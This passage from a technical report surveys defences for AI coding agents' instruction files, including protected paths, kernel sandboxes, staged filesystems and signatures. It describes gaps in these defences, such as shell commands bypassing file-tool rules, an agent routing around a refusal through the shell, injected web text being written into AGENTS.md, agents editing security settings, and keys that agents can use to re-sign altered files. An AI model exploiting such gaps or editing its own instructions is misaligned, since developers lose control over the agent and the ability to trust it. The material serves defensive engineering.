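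6. So the sentence can't guarantee that AGENTS.md, or the sentence itself, will stay as the maintainers wrote it.

Premise 1 follows from what an advisory rule is. Yan cites two systems, ContextCov and Prose2Policy, that turn written rules into executable checks. Such a system would give the sentence an effect beyond the model, but the resulting check would protect the file, and premise 4 would no longer hold.

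Premise 3 is the most open to dispute because it doesn't follow from the first two. The available evidence supports it, since even the most resistant model that Wang and colleagues tested accepted most attempts to change its identity files. Better training could greatly reduce that rate, and might even produce a model that no text could lead to break the rule. But the argument requires only one input that works, and testing can't establish that none exists.

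Premise 5 distinguishes this rule from most others. If an agent skips the tests before a commit, the rule about tests is still in AGENTS.md the next morning. If it breaks the rule against editing AGENTS.md, the rule itself may be gone, and the failure persists until somebody notices. Small risks therefore accumulate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent wrongly edits the file in one session out of 200, and that sessions are independent. The chance of at least one wrong edit over 200 sessions is

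1 − (1 − 1/200)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The maintainers could move the sentence to a place the agent can't edit, such as a system message stored on a server. The sentence would then survive every session, so premise 5 would no longer be a problem for it. But the first four premises would still apply, and the agent could still change AGENTS.md. An enforced rule is also weak if the agent can rewrite the settings file that contains it, which is why Anderson required the mechanism itself to be tamper-proof.

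### What written rules still do

By this argument, an instruction can't guarantee that an agent will leave a file alone, but it can still be useful, since a rule that prevents most unwanted edits is better than none. Yan, citing a 2026 review by Rashidi, reports that removing a single sentence stating a task's scope raised the share of actions outside that scope from 0.0% to 17.1%. Chen's compaction experiments also suggest that instructions affect what agents do. Neither result concerns edits to instruction files, but the approval instruction that Wang and colleagues tested did stop some harmful edits to them.

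How much a lower rate of unwanted edits helps depends on who causes them. If the agent sometimes tidies AGENTS.md on its own initiative, an instruction not to edit it may prevent nearly all of those edits, and the maintainers can undo the rest. An outsider who wants the file changed can try many wordings and needs only one to succeed, so the average rate across ordinary sessions is a poor measure of protection against outsiders.

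Written rules also cover matters that no fixed check can express. For example, the booking maintainers might want the agent never to turn an unverified claim from a web page into a standing instruction. To follow that rule, the agent has to judge where a claim came from and whether anything has confirmed it, which a path pattern can't do. Fixed checks also have gaps. Yan cites the same review as finding that the lists of forbidden commands shipped with products are 69.0 to 98.6% fragile.

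The maintainers can use both kinds of rule for the same file. They can enforce a block on all writes to AGENTS.md and add a sentence to the file asking the agent to put any proposed correction in its final reply. This gives the agent an acceptable way to report that a command no longer works. It might also discourage the agent from treating a refusal as an obstacle, as Gemini CLI's agent apparently did when it turned to the shell. Li and colleagues did not test whether an explanation would have changed that agent's behavior.

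## Read-only files, protected paths and sandboxes

The maintainers of the booking repository now want to block edits to AGENTS.md instead of only asking the agent not to make them. They can do this through the file's permissions, the scaffold, the operating system, another user account or another machine. These options differ in which programs they stop and who can remove the block.

### A read-only flag

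If the owner of AGENTS.md marks it as read-only, ordinary attempts to save changes fail, whether they come from the agent, a text editor or a build script. But OpenAI notes that Codex by default runs with a real user's permissions, which include removing the flag. On macOS and Linux, the flag also doesn't stop the file from being deleted or replaced, because permission to do that depends on the folder that contains it.

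The read-only flag also stays on one machine. Git records whether a file is executable but not whether it is writable, so other developers who download the repository get a writable AGENTS.md. The flag can still catch accidental edits, but it won't stop an agent that treats the write error as a fault to work around, as Gemini CLI's agent did with a refusal in Li and colleagues' experiments.

### Protected paths in a scaffold

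A *protected path* is a file or folder where the scaffold or sandbox blocks writes or requires approval for them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists Claude Code's protected paths as of September 2026. They include .git, where Git keeps the project's history, and .claude, which holds Claude Code's own settings. They also include the settings folders of several code editors, the files that run whenever a terminal opens, and .mcp.json, which configures helper programs that give the agent more tools. Other programs later run or follow much of what these files contain, so a harmful edit can take effect outside the session.

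Whether a write to one of these paths succeeds depends on the session's permission mode. In manual mode and the mode that accepts file edits in advance, the user must approve the write. In auto mode, a second model called the *classifier* decides. A mode for unattended runs refuses the write, and bypass mode allows it. An "allow" entry in the settings can't approve the write beforehand, but when prompted about a write to .claude, the user can approve all later writes to that folder for the rest of the session.

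CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md are not on the list, so Claude Code treats an edit to either file at the project's root like an edit to source code. It prompts the user first in manual mode, but not in accept-edits or auto mode. In September 2026, terminal sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans normally started in auto mode, so Claude Code could have added the time-zone line to AGENTS.md without a prompt.

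An altered CLAUDE.md could also influence the classifier. Claude Code removes tool results from the classifier's input, so text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly, but the input still includes CLAUDE.md. If the agent copied a sentence from the page into that file, the classifier could receive it in a later session as part of the project's own instructions.

The maintainers can close part of this gap with a "deny" entry for the instruction file, since deny entries apply even in bypass mode. A later edition of Anthropic's documentation describes a setting that, in every mode, stops Claude Code's file tools from writing to settings files, so the agent can't use those tools to remove the deny entry.

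All of these checks cover only the tool calls that the scaffold inspects. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 77, a shell command bypassed a rule on the scaffold's file tools. In 52, a filter on shell commands failed because it examined the command's text rather than its effect on the disk. Most of the reports are GitHub complaints, so the counts indicate how such checks fail but not how often.

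### How a sandbox applies a path rule

A sandbox moves the check into the kernel, the part of the operating system that carries out file operations for every program. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Git, package managers and test runners inherit the sandbox's limits when Codex runs them. If a build script tries to rewrite a protected file, the kernel blocks it, just as it would block the command that started the script.

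*Seatbelt*, the sandbox mechanism built into macOS, uses a profile, a list of rules about paths and other resources. The scaffold writes the profile and starts the command under it, and the kernel checks each file operation against the rules. A rule can combine conditions, for example to allow writes to a folder except in one of its subfolders.

*Landlock*, a Linux kernel feature, lets a process give up some of its rights before it runs the command. The process lists the folders where it can still write, and the kernel blocks writes elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues point out that a running process can add Landlock restrictions but can't remove them. However, permission to write to a folder extends to everything inside it. OpenAI found that Landlock alone could not prevent writes to .git when the surrounding repository was writable.

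*Bubblewrap*, another Linux tool, gives the command its own view of the disk. According to OpenAI, Codex builds this view by starting with the whole disk as read-only, adding the writable folders on top, and then covering the protected subfolders with read-only layers. The command and any processes it starts work only within this view. By May 2026, Codex used bubblewrap by default on Linux, together with a kernel filter on the requests a process can make, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

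A command running in the sandbox can't lift these limits, but the scaffold can rerun it without them and usually asks the user first.

### Codex's read-only .git folder

The first version of this protection in Codex shows how such a rule works in detail. Codex's "workspace-write" policy has a list of *writable roots*, folders in which commands may change files. Originally, a command could write anywhere inside them. OpenAI's *feat: make .git read-only within a writable root when using Seatbelt*, a change to Codex's source code, attached a list of read-only subpaths to each root. Codex looks for a folder named .git directly inside the root and adds it to the list if it exists. For a repository at *R*, Seatbelt then allows a write to a path *p* only if

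*p* ∈ tree(*R*) and *p* ∉ tree(*R*/.git),

where tree(*x*) means the folder *x* and everything below it. Codex first converts both paths to their real locations, because macOS has two names for some folders and a rule about one name might miss the other.

OpenAI added tests that try to create a file in three places under four policies:

| Sandbox policy | Beside the repository | In the repository | In .git |
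|---|---|---|---|
| Repository is the writable root | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Parent folder is the writable root | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read-only | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Full access | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The gap in the second row is deliberate. According to a comment in the tests, a user who starts Codex outside a Git repository has already accepted some risk, so Codex does not search further down for .git folders. A developer who starts Codex one folder above the booking repository would therefore lose the protection without changing any setting.

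Committing writes to .git, which is protected, so the command fails in the sandbox and Codex has to ask for permission. The protection stops the agent from silently altering the history, which holds the last committed version of AGENTS.md. It also covers Git's hooks, which are programs in .git that Git runs at set points, such as before a commit. These hooks might run outside the sandbox when a developer commits by hand.

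OpenAI later added .codex to the list, in preparation for storing settings inside the project, and included tests that try to write to the settings file and to a Git hook. The original version also did not cover repositories where .git is a small file pointing to a folder elsewhere. By April 2026, the protection on macOS covered both the pointer and its target, according to OpenAI's *codex-core*. By May, the general list also included a folder named .agents. AGENTS.md was still absent, so an agent in the default sandbox could edit its own project instructions.

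OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, in beta as of July 2026, that let users make paths of their choice read-only inside a writable project. The documentation's example protects the .devcontainer folder, and an entry for AGENTS.md should work the same way. Administrators can limit which profiles users may select.

### What five products protect by default

The table compares the defaults for the scaffolds' own file tools and shows whether each product sandboxes shell commands. The entries for Claude Code and Codex follow their makers' documentation where it covers the point, and the rest come from the comparison by Zhong and colleagues.

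| Product | Source and date | Instruction file in the project | Further protection inside the project | Files outside the project | Shell sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic, September 2026 | Approval in Manual mode, allowed in accept-edits and auto modes | .claude, .git, .vscode and others need approval in most modes | Approval | Optional |
| Codex | OpenAI, May 2026 | Allowed | Sandbox refuses writes to .git, .agents and .codex, and Codex can ask to go beyond it | Approval | On |
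| Cursor | Zhong and colleagues, 2026 | Allowed | Users can add a best-effort blocklist | Allowed | On |
| VS Code with Copilot | Zhong and colleagues, 2026 | Approval | No custom path rules | Refused | Optional |
| Gemini CLI | Zhong and colleagues, 2026 | Approval | Custom rules by tool, not by path | Refused | Optional |

The entries for Cursor, Copilot and Gemini CLI are based on the assumption that instruction files fall under the general policy for project files. The comparison may leave out narrower exceptions, since it describes Codex as allowing all project writes even though OpenAI lists three protected folders. It also names Landlock as Codex's sandbox, while OpenAI's documentation names bubblewrap. These details change quickly, so a team should check them for the version it uses.

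Both products with documented lists of protected paths protect settings and version control but leave the project's instruction file writable. This may be because a wrong setting can disable a check, while AGENTS.md looks like documentation that developers want agents to maintain.

### What a sandbox leaves outside

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's shell sandbox does not cover the built-in file tools, which follow permission rules, or hooks and local helper programs, which run with the user's full access. A file made read-only in the sandbox therefore also needs a matching deny rule for the file tools, and neither rule restricts a helper program that can write to the disk.

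Enclosing the whole scaffold avoids this problem. Anthropic offers containers, virtual machines and a separate sandbox runtime for this. A container is an isolated environment that shares the host's kernel, while a virtual machine runs its own operating system. According to Anthropic, the runtime needs no configuration to block writes at the project's root to Git hooks, .mcp.json, shell start-up files and the folders that define Claude Code's commands and subordinate agents. Its settings give denied writes precedence over allowed ones, so the maintainers could keep the project writable but deny writes to its instruction files.

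If the sandbox can't start because a required program is missing or the system doesn't support sandboxing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the command without it, according to Anthropic. Administrators can make it stop instead, which is safer for a team that relies on a read-only AGENTS.md because a developer may easily overlook a warning at the start of a long session.

Asking users to approve commands outside the sandbox creates a similar weakness. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox blocked legitimate tasks such as builds and tests, or left valuable files exposed inside its boundary. Users who repeatedly had to approve a rerun outside the sandbox sometimes turned it off. A rule that protects one file and leaves the rest of the project writable should cause fewer interruptions.

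### Another account or another machine

An administrator can store instructions in a folder that a developer's account can read but not change. The kernel then blocks writes from every program running under that account, including an agent in bypass mode, a text editor and a second agent. Only someone with administrator rights can lift the restriction. Claude Code's organisation-wide instruction file suits this arrangement, as does the organisation-level settings file that OpenAI's documentation places in a Linux system folder.

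The arrangement fails if the agent has administrator rights. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code will not start in bypass mode under the administrator account unless it detects that it is in a sandbox. This restriction applies only to bypass mode, so operators still have to choose an account without those rights for the agent.

Ownership works less well for the project's own AGENTS.md, because developers have to change the folder it is in and Git must be able to replace the file when the team updates the project. The maintainers could move their few permanent rules, such as the ban on editing the payment code, to the organisation-wide file and leave build commands in AGENTS.md. Protecting the organisation-wide file would not guarantee that the model follows its rules, because the model also reads AGENTS.md, which remains writable.

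Storing instructions on a server prevents local processes from changing the original directly. Whoever manages the service can still change it, and so might an agent with network access and a manager's saved login. Anthropic argues that effective sandboxing must restrict both file and network access. Codex's local sandbox blocks network access by default.

The scaffold may also keep a local copy of the remote text. The agent can follow an altered copy even when the server version is intact, so the copy needs protection or a fresh check against the original. Claude Code stores such a copy of an organisation's server-managed settings, and the later edition of its documentation adds the copy and its signature files to the protected paths.

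### Missing files, links and second agents

Path rules are harder to apply to files that don't exist yet. Codex's first .git rule took effect only if the folder already existed, and bubblewrap needs an existing path to attach a read-only layer to. In OpenAI's source, one version of the Linux code stopped with an error and prompted the user to create the missing path. In April, OpenAI (2026) described a change that skips the automatic rules for a missing .git or .agents but keeps the rule for a missing .codex.

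Adding a new instruction file can matter as much as altering an existing one. Codex, for example, would read a new AGENTS.override.md instead of a read-only AGENTS.md in the same folder. A write-protection rule therefore has to cover every filename the scaffold looks for, in every folder it searches, including names the team has never used.

Symbolic links, which are directory entries that point to a file or folder elsewhere, cause another mismatch between a name and a file. If several projects share one instruction file through links, a rule that protects only the link may leave the shared file writable. Claude Code checks where a link leads before it approves a write. Codex had several bugs with linked folders on Linux, and the April 2026 fix in OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* applies the restriction to the link's target.

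Renaming can have a similar effect, because an agent that is allowed to rename a folder above a protected file can move the file to a path that the rule doesn't mention. A bubblewrap layer should stay attached when its parent folder moves, but a check that compares names has to account for the new location. Protecting a whole folder, including its name and position, leaves fewer such cases than protecting one file deep inside a writable tree.

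A sandbox also doesn't restrict programs started outside it. If the developer runs Codex in a sandbox and another agent without one, the second agent can change files that are read-only for the first. The documented lists of protected paths do little to prevent this, because Codex and Claude Code each protect their own directory (.codex and .claude) but don't list the other's. Zhong and colleagues cite three reports in which agents with free write access to a project changed the code editor's security settings. The booking team would need the same rule in every product it uses, or a separate account for its agents.

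An unwanted edit to a personal instruction file in the home folder affects every project. Codex normally can't write to the folder that holds its copy, and Claude Code treats its folder in the user's home as protected. Both products therefore protect a developer's personal instructions better than the team's shared file. Cursor's file tools, however, can write outside the project by default, according to Zhong and colleagues. Of the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved damage or leaks outside the project, which is a strong reason to include the home folder in any protection plan.

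### Agents that operate the desktop

A computer-use agent can change a file without opening it in its own process. Suppose an agent can use the mouse and keyboard on a developer's desktop, and its scaffold runs in a sandbox that makes AGENTS.md read-only. The agent can still edit the file through a text editor that the developer already has open. The desktop started the editor, so the editor is not a child process of the agent and the sandbox does not restrict it. The editor has the user's ordinary permissions, so the kernel allows it to save the file.

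A list of forbidden applications would give only a little protection against a computer-use agent, because file managers, terminals, office programs and browsers can all change files. Through a browser, the agent may also be able to use a developer's logged-in session on the company's code-hosting site to edit AGENTS.md without touching the local disk. The restrictions therefore have to cover everything the agent can operate.

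A separate user account can keep the agent from changing the instruction files if the whole desktop session runs under that account and the account has no write access to them. This also requires keeping administrator passwords and the developer's saved logins where the agent can't use them. A virtual machine provides more separation because it has its own operating system and applications. The instructions can stay on the host, which passes them to the model or shares them with the virtual machine in a read-only folder, since the agent could change any file in a writable one.

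Neither arrangement stops the agent from changing instructions inside its own environment. An operator can remove unwanted edits by discarding the virtual machine after each task and starting the next task from a clean copy. But OpenClaw's notes and preferences are meant to last between sessions, so its owner would have to decide which files to carry over.

### A filesystem that holds back changes

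The protections described so far allow or block a write before it happens. Zhong and colleagues propose that the agent make most changes in a temporary view of the disk and that the user decide afterwards whether to keep them. They found 80 reports in which users had approved actions automatically, and 31 in which an approval prompt did not give enough information. For example, a prompt may show an ordinary build command but not the files that the build will change.

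*YoloFS* is a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent's commands and the real disk. It stores changes separately, which is called *staging*. Commands in the session see the new contents, but the original files stay as they were until the user commits the changes. The agent can't commit them itself. After each command, YoloFS records a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state if something went wrong.

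Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also has rules that apply before access. For each path, the user can allow all access, require approval for every access, require approval only for writes, make the path read-only or block it completely. When a command reaches a path that needs approval, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the path and operation. The rules also cover every program the command starts, and the kernel rejects attempts from the agent's side to change the rules.

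The booking maintainers could make AGENTS.md read-only or require approval for each write. They could also let the agent edit a staged copy, then review the time-zone line themselves before it reaches the real file. The kernel part of YoloFS has about 2,700 lines of code, and its companion program has 8,000. YoloFS is therefore much closer than a complete scaffold to meeting Anderson's requirement that a check be small enough to analyse, although it still depends on the rest of the Linux kernel.

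Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks, each a small project in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the changes in eight tasks without being told to look for damage. It accepted the changes in the remaining three, but they were still staged, so the user could reject them. Codex asked to run the command outside its sandbox in all 11 tasks, with a prompt that did not reveal the hidden effects.

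The three accepted changes are the most relevant to instruction files. In two of them, a command overwrote configuration files and the agent judged the new contents expected. In the third, a script copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original folder, which the agent took for normal deployment. A plausible new line in AGENTS.md resembles these changes more than the sudden loss of source files. The agent might well accept it, which would leave the user's final review as the remaining protection. This is an inference, because none of the tasks tested edits to an instruction file.

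A second test used 112 simple operations, such as copying or deleting a file, to measure interruptions:

| Configuration | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions in Claude Code but did no better than Codex on this measure. Its advantage over Codex is that its prompts name the file a command is about to touch. The test program approved every prompt and selected "don't ask again" where possible. The figures therefore measure how many prompts a user would face, but not whether the user would notice a harmful line in AGENTS.md.

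## Hashes, signatures and the record of where instructions came from

Write protection keeps AGENTS.md unchanged on one machine. A developer who downloads the booking repository to a new laptop needs to know whether her copy matches the text the maintainers approved and, if not, where the difference came from. Cryptographic checks are good at detecting a difference but much less useful for tracing its source.

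### Four kinds of evidence

A *hash*, or digest, is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of AGENTS.md changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Computing a hash requires no secret, so an agent that can edit both AGENTS.md and its recorded hash can change the file and update the hash to match.

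A *keyed hash*, or HMAC, mixes a secret key into the computation, so only someone with the key can produce the right value for an altered file. Checking the value requires the same key, so any program that can check AGENTS.md can also produce a valid value for an altered version.

A *digital signature* separates signing from checking. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. For a message *m*, the signer computes

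*s* = Sign(private key, *m*),

and anyone else can run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which either succeeds or fails. The developer's laptop needs only the public key, which is useless for signing.

An *attestation* is a signed statement about a file, for example that a certain workflow in a certain repository produced the AGENTS.md with a particular hash.

| Evidence | What a successful check shows about AGENTS.md | What remains unknown |
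|---|---|---|
| Hash | Its content matches the recorded hash | Who wrote the file or recorded the hash |
| HMAC | Its content matches what a holder of the secret key stamped | Which key holder stamped it |
| Signature | Its content matches what a holder of the private key signed | Whether the signer read it or had authority over the project |
| Attestation | A holder of the private key made this statement about this content | Whether the statement is true |

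### One changed word

Suppose AGENTS.md contains the rule "Run the tests before every commit", and the maintainers sign a statement containing the file's hash. Somebody later changes "before" to "after". When the developer next starts the agent, a checking program hashes AGENTS.md and compares the result with the hash in the signed statement. The two differ, so the program refuses to start the agent.

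If the person who made the change also wrote the new hash into the statement, the maintainers' signature would no longer match the statement. Signing it again with another key would fail if the checking program accepts only the maintainers' key. Deleting the signature would fail if the program rejects unsigned files. These checks work only if the person cannot alter the program or its list of accepted keys.

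Correcting a spelling mistake makes a file fail the signature check just as a harmful edit does, so the maintainers have to sign it again after every permitted change. Instruction files change often, so this can become a regular chore.

### From the file to a signed bundle

nolabs-ai's *nono* is an open-source sandbox for agents, built by the team behind Sigstore, a system that several large software registries use for signing. It has not yet reached version 1.0. Besides restricting what an agent can reach, it can sign instruction files and check them before the agent starts. With a stored key, nono signs AGENTS.md as follows:

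1. It reads the file and computes its SHA-256 hash.
2. It writes an *in-toto statement*, a standard format for claims about files. The statement contains the file's name, its hash and the name of the signing key.
3. It places the statement in an *envelope*, which holds a document together with its signature.
4. It signs the statement and a label for its format together, so the signature is not valid for the same bytes under another label.
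5. It packs the envelope into a *Sigstore bundle*, which also identifies the public key, and saves the bundle beside the file as AGENTS.md.bundle.

The check needs a *trust policy*, a file that lists the files to check, the signers to accept and the files to block. When the developer starts her agent through nono, the program hashes AGENTS.md and looks for it on the blocklist. It then opens the bundle and confirms that the statement concerns an instruction file and names AGENTS.md, so that a valid bundle for one file can't be used for another. Finally, it compares the hashes, verifies the signature and looks for the signer in the policy.

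The policy's mode determines what happens after a failure. In "deny" mode, a single failed file stops the agent from starting. "Warn" reports the failure and continues, and "audit" only records it. Unlike some security programs, which accept a key the first time they see it, nono never accepts a file just because it is the first copy seen.

The strict mode covers only the files the policy names. If the policy names none and the project has no multi-file bundle, nono checks nothing and lets the agent start. The policy file must also be signed, but nono doesn't check who signed it, because no higher document lists who may write a policy. A comment in the source code compares the user's acceptance of the first policy to accepting a server's key on first connection. The policy therefore has to be stored where the agent can't replace it. nono warns that a project's own policy is not authoritative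 unless the user also has one. A project can't weaken the enforcement mode the user has set.

### A stored key or a short-lived certificate

Stored keys are simple to use, but Red Hat's *Who really built that?* points out that a stolen key casts doubt on everything it ever signed, and a lost one stops the release process. Red Hat says most teams avoid the burden of keeping keys by not signing at all. In nono, signatures made with a stored key aren't recorded in a public log, so a team whose key has been copied has no central list to check for signatures it didn't make.

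Sigstore's alternative, called *keyless* signing, uses a certificate that expires soon after it is issued, so the signer has no long-lived key to guard. The signer proves an identity to a service called Fulcio, often through an account or an automated workflow. Fulcio issues the certificate, the signer signs the file, and a public log called Rekor records the signature. Anyone can later use the log entry to confirm that the file was signed while the certificate was valid.

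When a GitHub workflow signs a file, the certificate names the repository, the branch or tag, and the workflow file. nono checks the bundle's structure, the certificate's link to Fulcio, the log entry, the signature and the file's hash, and can also check the signer's identity. According to devops-actions' *nono-attest* (2026), a ready-made GitHub Action lets projects sign instruction files this way in their automated builds.

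In the booking repository, such a certificate could show that the release workflow on the main branch signed AGENTS.md. This would rule out a copy altered after release. But the workflow would also have signed the file if the agent had committed its time-zone line to the main branch, or if a maintainer had merged the line without reading it. The certificate would not identify the web page from which the agent may have taken the claim. An agent that can edit the workflow could also change what gets signed. The certificate documents how the whole file reached the developer, but tracing the origin of each line requires the change history and records of the agent's sessions.

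### A control plane for shared agent files

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) applies hashes and HMACs to a collection of agent files shared across an organisation. The design treats the files like software packages and uses ordinary code for all its checks, on the principle that one unpredictable component can't be trusted to control another. Madatha's implementation, Rel(AI)Build, keeps a SHA-256 hash for every file in the collection. When a developer installs a file, the program hashes the downloaded copy and stops if the result differs from the stored hash.

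The program then records what it installed, and from where, in a *lockfile* stamped with an HMAC. By default, it derives the key from the lockfile's path. Madatha acknowledges that any process running as the same user can read this key and forge a valid stamp. A coding agent normally runs as that user. The stamp therefore detects a careless edit or a bad merge, but it doesn't protect against an agent misled by injected text into changing the lockfile. Madatha suggests replacing the HMAC with an organisation's signing key, which Rel(AI)Build does not yet support.

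A log records each change with its time, user, folder and details. Madatha describes the log as hash-chained. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(entryᵢ ∥ *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where ∥ means that the two are joined. Altering an old entry then invalidates every later hash. The verification procedure printed in the paper, however, hashes each line separately. It would miss a deleted line, and also an altered line whose hash somebody had recomputed. A true chain would catch both, provided that its latest hash is stored somewhere the agent can't write. Otherwise the agent could rebuild the chain from the altered entry onwards.

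Because a hash shows only that a file has changed, Madatha adds a measure of how much. It compares the set of words *A* in the last version a person reviewed with the set *B* in the current one:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

A value of 0.80 or more counts as low risk. An AGENTS.md might contain 100 different words, with "before" occurring once and "after" not at all. Replacing "before" with "after" leaves 99 shared words out of 101, so *J* is about 0.98 and the program reports low risk, although the rule about tests now means the opposite. If both words also occur elsewhere in the file, *J* stays at exactly 1. Madatha acknowledges that one added word would not raise a flag and that nobody has tested the thresholds against changes in agents' behaviour. The measure may help a team find large rewrites, but it can't replace the hash.

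Madatha stresses that the evaluation is narrow. Using a collection of 237 agent definitions, he altered files after the program had recorded their hashes, and the installation check caught all 10 cases. This confirms that the code compares hashes correctly, but it provides no evidence about attacks in practice. None of the 10 cases involved a forged stamp.

Madatha also surveyed 10,008 public repositories to find out how configuration files spread. After allowing for forks (deliberate copies of a repository), 10.1% of the files were exact duplicates of a file in another repository. In 75.5% of all duplicate pairs, forks included, the two files belonged to different organisations. Madatha concludes that agent files circulate as undeclared shared components, which would be a good reason to record their origin. But of the about 30,600 files behind the 10.1% figure, 24,436 are workflow files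 for automated builds and only 6,145 configure agents, so the rate for instruction files alone could be much higher or lower.

### Signed and verified

According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, signing proves that the released skill is the one that was signed, but not that it is safe. NVIDIA therefore has its teams scan and review a skill before they sign it. In NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, scanning is used to check whether the content appears safe, evaluation to check whether the skill is useful, and signing to check whether users received what the reviewers saw.

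Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, builds a permission system on this distinction. Metere, whose company makes a hardened agent scaffold, argues that a skill is untrusted code until somebody has verified its behaviour, however respectable its signer. Without such verification, a person has to approve every action that the scaffold can't undo, such as sending an e-mail. Metere expects busy users to start approving everything. Each skill would therefore carry a signed description, or *manifest*, listing the actions it may take and how far somebody has verified it:

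| Level | What somebody has established | Actions that can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing about the skill's behaviour | A person or the operator's policy decides each one |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its listed actions | Listed actions proceed without a prompt |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests under attack | As for declared, but the scaffold stops the session if the log and the effects disagree |
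| Formal | A program can check a proof that the skill stays within its list | As for tested |

Metere calls the formal level aspirational. The test for the two highest levels is that an effect occurs if and only if the log contains an approved and executed request for it. The changelog skill would fail if its script sent an e-mail that the log doesn't mention, or if the log recorded an e-mail that the script never sent.

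Before a session reads any outside material, the scaffold checks that the manifest is complete, that its signer is on a trusted list and that the signature matches the content. It also checks that both the signer and the operator are cleared for the skill's claimed security classification, and that the signer is allowed to vouch for that level. It then registers the listed actions. If any step fails, the skill does not load. The scaffold never raises a skill's level during a session.

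This scheme suits the changelog skill, which the booking team downloaded from a public collection. A signature would identify the publisher, but the skill would start as unverified. The scheme suits AGENTS.md less well, because the scheme's levels concern what an agent does, not whether a statement is true. A false note about the time zone requires no unusual action, so a skill containing it could stay within its list and still distort every test. The declared level also depends on how carefully the signer read the skill. Metere's argument gives a good reason to separate identifying the publisher from verifying the skill, but somebody still has to verify it, and a busy reviewer can approve a manifest without proper scrutiny as easily as a prompt.

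### Old versions

If somebody restores last month's AGENTS.md together with its old bundle, the content, name and signer all match. When nono signs with a stored key, the statement it signs contains no version number for the file, and its documented checks don't cover whether a newer signed version exists. The restored file would therefore pass, even if the maintainers had since added the rule about the payment code.

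Metere puts a version number in the signed manifest. The number can only rise, so a scaffold that has accepted version 12 of a skill rejects version 11. Maintainers can still restore an earlier text by signing it again as version 13. A new laptop has no record of earlier versions, so it would accept version 11 unless it first gets the current number from a trusted server. The agent also must not be able to change the record of the highest number accepted. A small team may find it easier to blocklist the hashes of withdrawn versions, which works as long as somebody remembers to add them and every machine receives the update.

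### Edits after the check

A check at the start of a session can miss a later edit. Claude Code, for example, rereads CLAUDE.md after compaction, which may happen hours after the check. nono therefore makes files read-only for the session once they pass. On Linux it also intercepts attempts to open files and checks each instruction file the first time a program opens it, including files that appear later. It can't do this on macOS, so in deny mode it won't start there if a file that the policy names exactly is missing. Otherwise, the agent could create the file during the session and read it as trusted text. If the policy uses a pattern such as "all files ending in .md", new files that match the pattern go unchecked on macOS.

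Metere likewise forbids the agent to edit a loaded skill without approval, and any attempt leaves a log entry with the hashes from before and after. An approved edit creates a new skill, which somebody must verify before the next session. A scaffold could go further by hashing the exact text it is about to put into the model's input, which leaves no time between the check and the use.

### Text outside the signature

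A signature on a file covers the links in it, but not the content they point to. In the case of the externally editable constitution, a signature on the agent's memory file would have stayed valid while the linked rules changed. Skills raise the same problem. NVIDIA notes that a skill can include instructions for an agent to fetch remote content, and a signature on the skill's folder would not cover that content.

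The maintainers can copy the linked text into the repository and sign it there, or they can put its hash in the signed file so that the scaffold can check the download. Neither method works for a page that is supposed to change, such as a list of current bugs.

Local files can fall outside a signature too, including a skill's scripts and the files a CLAUDE.md imports. NVIDIA signs the whole skill folder, including scripts and reference documents, and its strict check should fail if anyone adds an unsigned file. An option makes the check ignore added files, but NVIDIA advises against using it for releases without a documented reason. nono can cover up to 1,000 files with one signature.

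### Keys within the agent's reach

If the agent can use the signing key, a valid signature on AGENTS.md shows little more than that some process on the developer's account signed the file. Rel(AI)Build's HMAC has this weakness by default. A private key in the developer's keystore is better protected, but the agent can still sign with it, without copying it, if the agent can run the signing command and the keystore doesn't ask for confirmation. Metere excludes a stolen signing key from the threats his scheme addresses.

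The usual remedy is to keep the signing key off the developer's machine. A maintainer can store it on a device that requires a touch for every signature, or leave the signing to a workflow that runs only after somebody has approved the change. The developer's machine then holds only public keys, which an agent cannot use to forge a signature. Protection still depends on who or what starts the check. NVIDIA relies on the user or an automated build to run the verification command, and nono checks AGENTS.md only when the developer starts her agent through nono. If she starts the agent directly, nothing verifies the signature, so the arrangement fails Anderson's requirement that a check always be invoked.

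### Who signs instructions now

Signing has advanced furthest for skills, which people distribute much like software. NVIDIA publishes a catalogue of scanned and signed skills, each with a card describing its owner, dependencies and limitations. skillledger, an open-source tool, can build, sign, publish and verify skills using Sigstore's keyless method, and can audit those already installed for several agents. Chainguard offers its customers a beta catalogue of reviewed skills with an audit trail. These projects come from publishers and security companies, and their existence is little evidence of how many users check a signature before installing a skill.

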